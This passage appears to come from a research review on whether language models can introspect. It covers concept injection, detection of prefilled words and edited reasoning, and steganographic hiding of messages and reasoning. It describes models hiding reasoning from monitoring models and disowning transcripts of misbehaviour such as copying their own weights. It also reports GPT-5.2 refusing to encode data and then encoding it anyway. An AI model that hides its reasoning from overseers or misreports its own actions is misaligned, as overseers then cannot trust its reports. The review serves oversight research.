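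Qwen could do well without an explanation of how introspection might work. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked it a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Its accuracy was then 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text as long as the explanation, where guessing would give 50%. Under the original question, the explanation raised accuracy only to 70%, and it also helped when the prompt falsely said that researchers had fine-tuned the weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Nobody has satisfactorily explained these differences, and a prompt that elicits honest detection from one model may impair it in another.

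Part of the effect may also arise because injection shifts uncertain answers in general. Injection hardly changed Qwen's answers to easy factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift on the question about injection was 39.1 points, so there may be an additional effect on questions about the injection itself.

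### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers and recorded separately whether the model claimed to detect an injected concept and whether it named the right one. The table shows the lowest and highest rates for each measure across layers, as shares of the coherent answers.

| Model | Claims a detection | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
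| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Neither model claimed a detection in the trials without an injection, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models could identify the concept, but only imprecisely, we would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

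On this view, correct names come mostly from the injection, because a model steered towards bread becomes more likely to write "bread". Two further results support this. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Correct names also appeared later in the answers, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses, apparently because the continued steering takes time to overcome the default guess.

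This explanation weakens one part of Lindsey's result. To succeed, the model had to both detect the injected concept and name it correctly. Steering may have produced the correct name as a side effect, but that would not explain the detection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offered evidence that information about the injected concept remains after steering stops. They injected one of nine concepts, removed the injection and asked Qwen to pick the concept's number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write the concept's name could not produce the right answer. They measured success as mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the injected concept from the model's choices. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model's choice, read from layer 62, was almost always right for "programming" and usually right for "death",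 but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept's effects can persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that identification was best under a prompt where detection was at chance.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias that Lindsey's control questions would miss. They kept the wording about injected thoughts but asked whether another model had received one. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model roughly as often as about itself. Even at a setting where it said "yes" more often about itself, in 29% of coherent answers it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injection, so at these layers Qwen has some real ability to detect injections but is also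 quite willing to agree with strange suggestions.

A small model's reports of injected thoughts may reflect only a general bias towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared answers to a question about an injected thought with answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama 3.1 8B, stronger injections changed this bias but did not make the model more sensitive to the injection.

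### Confusing an injection with an odd prompt

A model can detect something unusual without detecting a change to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection needs both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents its own representations rather than merely using them. They accept that concept injection tests privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But they object that in Lindsey's design, "my state is unusual" and "someone altered my activations" are true on exactly the same trials.

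The experimenters therefore added trials in which they injected nothing, but the user's message told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections, although both had detected real injections with few false alarms. The models still couldn't tell the cases apart when they were given "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the extended one.

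An instruction to be obsessed with bread changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something odd about its state is not entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from, so the experiment doesn't show that these models cannot introspect. It does show that investigators should not take the models literally when they say someone has altered their activations.

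Singh and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of a method developed by Li Ji-An and colleagues. In this method, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Models may not need access to their activations to succeed, because simple classifiers trained on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes the text, matched or beat them. In a related task with labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

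The same problem affected a study of whether models can identify when they rely on their own knowledge and when they rely on a false statement in the prompt. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the right one of three categories 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models after they were shown examples. Labels computed from a model's activations are therefore not necessarily private, because anyone may be able to predict them from the text. This finding doesn't weaken the results of concept injection experiments, where the text contains no clues to the injected concept.

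### A pain state that changes behaviour but not reports

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models report a state that affects what they do. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had previously found a direction in activation space that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they answered ordinary questions, then asked the models whether anything had changed. They could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing.

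Injecting the direction also changed the models' writing, so Ferrara tested how much they could infer from their own altered words. In a text-only condition, a model saw its earlier answer with no injection anywhere. Any additional reports of pain with the injection would have to come from the internal state, but there were almost none. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen never named pain in 2,880 trials with the injection, which included runs with and without an adapter that discourages it from denying feelings.

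The table compares ways of detecting the state across the models. "Normal strength" is roughly the strength used in the earlier work on pain.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the model while the injection continues, at normal strength | names pain in at most 1.9% of reports |
| Asking an ordinary copy about the altered text, at high strength | identifies pain in 15–79% of texts |
| A probe separating pain from sadness, using the internal state | 98–100% accuracy |
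| The same kind of probe, using only activations from the altered text | 58–77% accuracy |
| A trained adapter that reports the state | correct on all held-out tasks |

The second row shows the opposite of privileged access, since an outside reader of the text often recognised pain when the affected model did not report it. At high strength, the affected model's answers were reduced to self-reproach, so asking it was of little use as a test. Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else.

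The state affected the model's behavior. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and in 16–29% under a sadness direction. An overseer who relied on self-reports would have missed a state that made the model much more likely to choose a harmful action.

Trained denial doesn't seem to fully explain why the models fail to report injected states. When Ferrara used the adapter that discourages denials of feeling, one wording of the question led the smaller Qwen to report "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90–96% of answers, but it also did so without an injection. Training the models to report the state worked perfectly on new tasks but barely transferred to new states. Adapters trained on some directions named unfamiliar ones correctly at most 6% of the time,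 so they had learned to name particular patterns rather than to describe their internal states in general.

Models may be able to report only some of their internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, proposes that models have a privileged set of representations that they can put into words. The researchers find these representations by measuring how activations affect a model's eventual outputs across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A pain state outside this set could change a model's choice without appearing in its reports, but Ferrara's experiments did not test that explanation.

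Ferrara's result is compatible with the evidence that other models detect injections. It covers three models of at most 32 billion parameters, and an earlier study with the same method, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found no reports above chance in eight open-weight models. At the highest strength, under one wording, Llama also signalled that something had changed in 8 of 120 trials where it did not do so from the text alone, though it did not call the change pain. Lederman and Mahowald saw a stronger version of this pattern in larger models.

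### The circuit behind a "no"

Examining a model's internal activity can test whether detection is more than a push towards "yes". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B. They used a separately trained tool to break the network's activity into features, patterns that respond to particular inputs. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, respond to disturbances in different directions. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

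When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' disturbed activity into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one in up to 25.1% of cases.

The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. A simple tendency to say "yes" would not produce this result, because if pushing the model in one direction made it agree, pushing it the opposite way should make it disagree.

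The ability to detect injected thoughts appears during post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, detection improved with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, but not with training on example answers. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject, so detection may be a by-product of learning to compare answers.

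Post-training also seems to reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction that controls Gemma's refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. The model without the vector therefore had more usable information than its reports showed. The gates may also explain why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the signal fade in Qwen's last layers, but nobody has tested this.

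### Anomaly detection and self-monitoring

The gates fit Singh's objection rather well, because a default "no" that many kinds of disturbance can switch off is close to a general alarm. Zou, Sun and colleagues argued in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026) that the mechanism is more selective. They showed models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so a model could not use anything it had already written.

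| Model | Finds the injected word | Says "none" when there is no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Zou and colleagues found that a group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the models reported any position, while one or two later heads influenced which position they chose. When the researchers gave the first group the activity from an injection at one word and the later heads the activity from an injection at another, the models named the second word in about 38–40% of trials and the first in 3–5%. Guessing among ten words would pick any given word 10% of the time. Restoring the first group to its normal activity made the models answer "none" more often, even when the later heads had the location. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not translate the injection directly into an answer.

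They also injected random directions of the same size as the concept patterns. The models located these at most 7% of the time and reported a position no more often than without an injection. They argue that a general detector of large disturbances should have responded to the random directions too.

That comparison favours the concepts, however. Zou and colleagues searched the models' English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best, but did not select the random directions. Random directions of equal size may also disturb the later layers less than concept directions do. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random patterns in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength. The mechanism evidently responds more to some directions than to others, but it could still be an alarm that is sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance.

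The successful injection experiments provide strong evidence for privileged access. The text is identical with and without an injection, the better controls rule out a general bias towards "yes", and changing the circuit changes the report. Critics have shown that such reports are often wrong about the content and cause of the disturbance, and that several models make no such reports. Neither side has shown whether the successful models represent their own states as states. Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' total size passes a threshold. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but few people would call it introspective. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection if further processing controls what the model reports.

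A model could be good at noticing injected thoughts about owls and still not notice that its training has made it favour owls. An injected concept is a sudden disturbance that doesn't fit the conversation, and the circuits found so far respond to disturbances. A hidden preference that training has built into the weights affects every conversation, so it may produce no disturbance for those circuits to detect.

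## Whether models notice words placed in their own past turns

A prefill adds words to the model's own turn, whereas concept injection changes the model's activations without changing its text. A model that could tell prefilled words from the ones it meant to write would have part of the ability to notice unintended content in its own outputs. Several models can sometimes do this, but they seem to rely mostly on features of the text that another reader could also notice.

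A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whose turn it is, and words inserted into the model's turn get the same marker as its own words. These markers strongly influence what models claim to have written. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compared how six models represented the same text in their own turn and in the user's turn, and found the eight directions at each layer along which the two differed most. When the experimenters gave a model's own message the values of a user's message along those directions, the model claimed to have written it at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit led the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models to claim they had written a user's message. A model therefore seems inclined to accept whatever appears in its own turn as its own writing unless it has other evidence that it isn't.

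### Odd content, unfamiliar style and earlier activations

Suppose a model is asked to name the word that comes to mind when it reads "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and someone inserts "bread" as its answer. The model might deny writing the word because bread has nothing to do with paintings. If the inserted answer were longer, the model might notice an unfamiliar style, which is the skill that authorship tests try to measure. It might also compare the word with the answer it predicted while reading the sentence. The activations from that reading contain the prediction, and the model keeps them in its stored keys and values, so it can detect a mismatch.

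A model could notice placed words because their content is odd, their style is unfamiliar, or they don't match its earlier activations. An outside reader could also notice odd content, or an unfamiliar style if they know how the model writes. The mismatch with earlier activations depends on information that isn't in the text, so a model is introspecting only if it uses that mismatch.

### Making a model accept "bread"

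Lindsey isolated this mismatch in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude models read a sentence and had to name the word it brought to mind, but Lindsey filled in a random word as the answer. When the user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey next injected the pattern for the inserted word, such as "bread", into the activations at the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. In the "bread" example, it called its reason bizarre and took the claim back, but Lindsey still counted the response as acceptance.

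The text was the same with and without the injection, so neither odd content nor style can explain the drop in denials. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two main controls. The first injected the pattern for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would reduce denials, and the matching pattern reduced them more. The second injected the matching pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the user's question, and had no similar effect. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence under the same injection, to check that the injection had not overwritten it.

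Denials dropped most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and less in many of the other Claude models. The smaller drops are weak evidence because each model's score is its best result from any combination of layer and injection strength. With only 50 pairs, a model with no real effect could easily score a little above zero this way.

The injection worked best in a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting two thirds of the way through, where the model had best detected injected thoughts, had no effect here. The two abilities therefore probably use different mechanisms, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the word in the answer with the word the earlier activations had predicted.

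"Intention" may be too strong a word for what the model uses to answer. An injection of "bread" might make bread seem related to the painting, so that the model treats the word as a reasonable association. Lindsey's experiment shows that Opus uses its earlier activations when it answers, which no outside reader could do. It doesn't show that Opus represents those activations as its own plan, as Singh and colleagues would require.

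### Replacing what a model stored about the question

G. and Lindsey found related evidence in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They told it that researchers had written the start of its answer (a "prefill") in half of all cases, and asked it to end with a verdict on whether this had happened. In one test, the user asked it to think of a food, and the researchers began its answer with "Haggis is". In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the keys and values from the haggis request made it wrongly report a prefill.

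The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to analyse that answer. The model apparently makes the comparison only when it gives a verdict, so it may not be checking its words as it writes them. The verdict also doesn't depend on the internal signal of surprise that makes a model less confident after someone else's text. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and uncertainty, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the swap had the full effect.

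However, the stored keys and values contain the request itself as well as any plan for answering it. After the swap, they indicate that the user asked about haggis, so an answer about another food would not fit the request. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on what the model stored about the user's message, but this could be the topic of the request rather than an intended answer.

The models' explanations do not settle whether they notice inserted words. In one printed example, Llama, which had been told to look for changes of style, correctly reported a prefill and said that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. But the swap reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so an explanation like this may not describe what decided the verdict.

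### Opinions the model does not hold

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice in all seven rewordings, then inserted text that argued for one side. The text was unfinished reasoning, the first words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its side of the conversation, and told it to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning. They also recorded whether the model went along with the inserted opinion.

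The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's results when the inserted text opposed its usual choice. Like the corrected score in the authorship tests, balanced accuracy gives inserted and genuine texts equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Inserted text | Flagged | Balanced accuracy | Flagged, but went along with the opinion | Not flagged, but rejected the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 35% | 68% | 11% | 25% |
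| Start of an answer | 35% | 68% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 55% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never flagged a genuine text, but it missed most of the insertions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, flagging 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

To separate the effects of style and content, Wang and colleagues had each model write the inserted arguments itself, then had other models reword them without changing the position. Rewording multiplied the odds that Opus would flag a text by 4.7, while opposing its preference multiplied them by only 1.7. But opposing its preference multiplied the odds that it would reject the opinion by 32, and rewording made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash also flagged more texts when they opposed its preference,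 but rewording had no effect on its flagging, unlike that of the Claude models.

Some models that seemed unable to detect anything missed small differences in style but noticed large ones. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of texts rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of those rewritten in lisping internet baby talk. DeepSeek V3 flagged at most 8% of texts even in styles like these.

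A mismatch with earlier activations probably contributed little to Opus's reports of inserted opinions. If Opus compared the inserted opinion with a stored preference, it should have detected the insertion more easily on questions where its preference was firmer. The researchers added questions on which Opus's choices were less consistent. Opus went along with the inserted opinion more often on those questions, but it flagged insertions about equally often at every level of consistency.

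Odd content can also lead a model to reject an inserted statement without noticing that someone else wrote it, so an overseer cannot treat a correction as proof of detection. In a version with moral questions and statements about seeking power, Opus rejected 87% of the opinions inserted as reasoning, up from 49% on the harmless questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. When one inserted answer said that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, Opus reversed it and described the earlier answer as its own overthinking.

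When Opus could reason before its verdict, its explanations for flagging inserted openings most often cited an unfamiliar voice (77%), and 57% mentioned claims of experiences Opus doesn't have, such as enjoying chewy sweets. For inserted reasoning, 97% of explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible block of reasoning before the answer. But a genuine answer that Wang and colleagues print has the same kind of block, and Opus rarely flagged genuine answers, so the block can't be the whole reason it flagged inserted reasoning.

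### The effect of wording, success and formatting

How well a model detects insertions depends heavily on how the question is asked. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning was 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for, and 96% when Opus could reason first. For complete earlier answers, accuracy rose from near chance to about 70%. Accuracy was lower in every case when the question didn't mention tampering. Warning Opus at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also made Opus abandon 12% of its genuine earlier answers, up from 1%.

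A better-informed question didn't always help on longer transcripts. Wang and colleagues showed models complete records of software repairs and of chats in which another model played the user, some from the model itself and some from other models. The table gives balanced accuracy for four wordings of the question.

| Model and transcripts | Plain question | Insertion not mentioned | Told to reason first | Signs described |
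|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, software | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, software | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chats | 52% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74% | 54% | 66% | 73% |

When asked only the plain question about software, Opus 4.5 appears to recognise its own work and Opus 4.6 does not, but asking the models to reason first reverses this result.

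Some verdicts depended on things other than who wrote the repair. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini answered, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.5 sometimes justified answering "not me" by citing tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Researchers couldn't see these tags in the ordinary transcript viewer, and removing them noticeably changed Opus's verdicts on some of the data.

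Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had done something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights without permission. There were no comparable transcripts of Opus misbehaving, so the 88% could reflect a general tendency to disown bad behaviour, which would be dangerous in a model that really had misbehaved.

Another test used conversations that none of the tested models had written. Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one of the assistant's turns in some versions, and asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80, while GPT-4o scored 0.43. This measures how well models notice an inconsistent passage in someone else's conversation, which they can do without introspection. When the same models were only told to continue the conversation, fewer than 1%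 of their replies mentioned tampering.

### Changes to a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers sometimes edit that reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice such edits. The models worked on mathematics competition problems, graduate science questions and a broad academic test. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and warned the models that their reasoning might have been changed. Without a warning, the models detected the edits no better than chance.

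In one condition, the model received finished reasoning and gave its verdict along with the final answer. Accuracy was usually a little above 50%, but often not significantly. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the science and academic questions were indistinguishable from guessing. The models did about as poorly when the researchers replaced all of their reasoning with another model's on the same problem.

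In the other condition, the researchers altered the first half, and the model had to note any change while continuing to reason. Accuracy was similar or lower, and sometimes below chance. Napa and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well while they reason than in their final answers, so in some of these failures the model may have noticed the change but not reported it.

To test whether familiarity with their own reasoning helped the models, the researchers repeated the first condition with reasoning from other models. Detection was about as good, with no significant difference for any model. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. That is the most likely explanation, but the comparison can't rule out a small advantage for a model's own reasoning. The academic test had only 200 questions, so each result has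 a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the models' accuracy was already low, which left little room for it to fall.

Most of what the models noticed was odd content. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the academic test. They almost never found a reworded step or the place where a step was missing. When the researchers inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous one, the models found it at a rate well below chance.

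These experiments gave the models little chance to use earlier activations, because the researchers supplied the edited reasoning as new input and the models computed their activations afresh from the edited words. After a deletion, nothing in their stored keys and values came from the missing half, so they could only detect that the text didn't continue as they had predicted. Napa and colleagues also caution that the most capable commercial models may do better. They could not test those models because developers do not allow prefilled reasoning.

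### Words the model did choose

In all these tests, someone else chose the suspicious words or removed some of the model's own. An unintended trace is in words the model chose itself, so comparing them with its earlier activations would not reveal it. For example, a model that writes the digit 8 in 12% of places instead of 10% gives 8 a probability of 12% just before each digit, and every other digit 9.8%. An 8 therefore has a surprise of −ln(0.12), or 2.12 nats, compared with 2.33 for any other digit. If the model searched its list for unintended digits by looking for surprising ones, it would be least likely to flag the 8s.

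Lindsey's experiment suggests the same problem. Opus accepted "bread" as its own when researchers had put the concept into its earlier activations, and it didn't recognise that the concept came from outside. A system prompt about owls, or training that creates a preference for owls, also changes the activations before each word. The words would then match the activations, and the model could truthfully report that it had meant to write every number on its list.

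To find the trace, the model would have to compare its predictions with those it would have made without the prompt or the training. Generating text doesn't require computing that second set of predictions. Amram's method makes this kind of comparison from outside the model.

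## Whether models can decode their own hidden messages

A deliberate code is much easier to report than an accidental trace because a reader who knows the rule can apply it in reverse. Models given the rule can often decode messages hidden by copies of themselves. But hardly any researchers have asked a model to explain a code it picked up in training, and most tested models can't yet carry out hidden reasoning in text that looks ordinary.

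*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides a message it was given. In encoded reasoning, it reasons in text that is unreadable but not disguised. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another, and reads back what it has hidden so it can take the next step.

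A model told to hide a message has that message in its prompt, so it could report the message without looking at its own text. The steps of a hidden calculation are not in the prompt, so a model would have to read them from its text or find them in its activations to report them.

### Messages read with the rule

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide short phrases in answers to everyday requests, using six rules. Each model wrote 2,400 texts, then received each one back with the request and the rule and tried to recover the phrase. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 89% of its own messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 59%, and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 53%.

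A failure can mean that the writer never hid the message properly or that the reader missed it. In 168 of the 2,379 failures, a program could rebuild the message from the text, so the reader missed it. The cause of the other failures is harder to determine because the program recognises only certain patterns.

Readers also corrected mistakes. Under two of the rules, they recovered 294 messages that the writer had not encoded exactly as instructed. Such correction helps recover a message but can get its details wrong. When the researchers edited texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one character, Gemini returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in only four. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini's answers clearly depended on the texts, but it seems to have filled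 in what the phrase probably said, so an investigator could rely on the gist of such a report more than on its exact wording.

Some of the rules specified how to turn a phrase into symbols but not how the symbols should appear in the text. Gemini often improvised a pattern for this, and copies of Gemini were very good at reading it. On 158 texts that shared one such pattern, 153 of them written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

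A copy of the model that wrote the text succeeds where other models fail, but much of this advantage, which looks like privileged access, disappeared when the researchers told the other models how to find the symbols. On 72 of Gemini's texts, this raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. When the researchers gave them the symbols directly, GPT rebuilt all 72 messages and Claude rebuilt 56. A copy of Gemini may do well because it shares the writer's weights and so tends to guess the pattern the writer chose. Gemini may also be better at finding patterns. The researchers could not test the reverse case, with Claude or GPT as the writer, because those models improvised too rarely.

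A model can also design an encoding rule, describe it and pass on the description. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B to do this, requiring it to write the description first and rewarding it when a fresh copy decoded the hidden values. The copy saw only the text and the description, and it recovered 99% of the values, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models can therefore describe a code well enough for a copy to use it, at least when trained this way.

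### Reasoning and hiding at the same time

The same study tested whether models could hide reasoning as easily as messages. In one task, the model had to track a switch through a series of instructions, each of which flipped it or left it alone. It had to hide the state of the switch after every instruction in an answer to an unrelated question. The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning, so it had to work through the problem in the answer itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B after reinforcement learning.

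| Ability | Correct values when researchers supplied the rule | Values a fresh copy recovered when the model designed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a given message | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Encoded reasoning | nearly 100% | 98% |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% | 54–59% |

A program read the values in the middle column, so reading errors can't explain the 69%. The model hid the first value correctly but was close to guessing from the third onwards. The likely reason for the 54–59% is that the writer had lost track of the switch, so the copy had few correct values to find.

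Eight strong models showed the same pattern when Schulz and colleagues gave them instructions and examples but no training. They hid messages well but got only the first few steps of a hidden calculation right. The researchers think the models worked out those steps internally and then wrote down the results, which would be messaging rather than reasoning. They suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model has to read the previous value, compute the next one, hide it and continue an ordinary sentence in a single pass through the network. They did not test this hypothesis.

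Training on worked examples helped more. It taught the models steganographic reasoning in 6 of 11 combinations of model and task, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging had.

An earlier study, *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by prompting alone. It first tested 34 models on hiding a known sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On sequences with four digits in total, it hid 92% of the numbers correctly and got the entire sequence right 54% of the time. It hid eight single digits perfectly, but with fifty digits it got only 12% of the numbers right. A program read the sequences, so these figures measure how well the models write hidden messages, not whether they can read them.

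Karpov then asked five models to solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes while hiding their working in an answer to another question. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitoring model detected nothing, and the model failed on the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. Success rates were usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any model on any type of problem. The strict definition lowers these rates, but hidden reasoning also did worse than full stops in a direct comparison. Among the problems that only one of the two methods solved, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 with full stops and none with hidden reasoning, while GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 with full stops and 11 with hidden reasoning.

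Schulz and colleagues found one important exception, a bag-packing puzzle. The answer lists many trial packings, and it hardly matters which ones the model tries, so the text has room for hidden values that don't interfere with the answer. On this puzzle, GPT-5.5 solved the hidden problem 92% of the time from instructions and examples alone, compared with 46% when it had to answer without working. The other eight models failed. Qwen3.6-35B learned the skill in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned it even when the only accuracy reward was for the final hidden answer.

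The models that succeeded seem to read their own hidden values. When the researchers changed one value partway through, most models carried the error forward and the others lost track. Beyond the first three or four steps, none returned to the correct values. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models reason through the hidden text.

The strongest models may not be limited in the same way. Both studies tested leading models only by prompting, and Schulz and colleagues did most of their training on smaller ones. They also note that in each setting, the more capable model was the one that learned steganographic reasoning.

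### Using a code without explaining it

A model can use a code without being able to explain it. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to follow a coin through a series of flips, and penalised it for writing the words it would normally use. The model replaced them with arbitrary symbols and went on solving the problem. (In this report's terms, this is encoded reasoning rather than steganography, because the symbols aren't disguised as ordinary text.) When the researchers filled in the first symbol themselves, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, which shows that the symbols carried the reasoning. The training did not require the model to say what they stood for.

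Qwen described its rule before using it, but a code learned through rewards may exist only as a tendency in a model's weights, like the recipe model's avoidance of butter.

A model's statements about hiding a message can also be wrong. GPT-5.2 refused about half of Karpov's requests to hide a sequence, but in 6 of 644 trials it refused and then hid part of the sequence. In one of these trials, the model first said it could not help with hidden encoding, then encoded six of the eight digits in the right order. An overseer who believed the refusal would have had no reason to examine the rest of the answer.

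The most direct test would be to show a model its own coded reasoning in a new conversation, without the coding rule, and ask what it means. No one seems to have tested this systematically. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, which often used words such as "marinade" and "vantage" in its reasoning where they made no obvious sense. Users who gave o3 strings of these words in new conversations reported that it sometimes ignored them and sometimes treated them as a puzzle. In one attempt, it counted letters and rearranged initials, then started repeating the words without identifying the connection.

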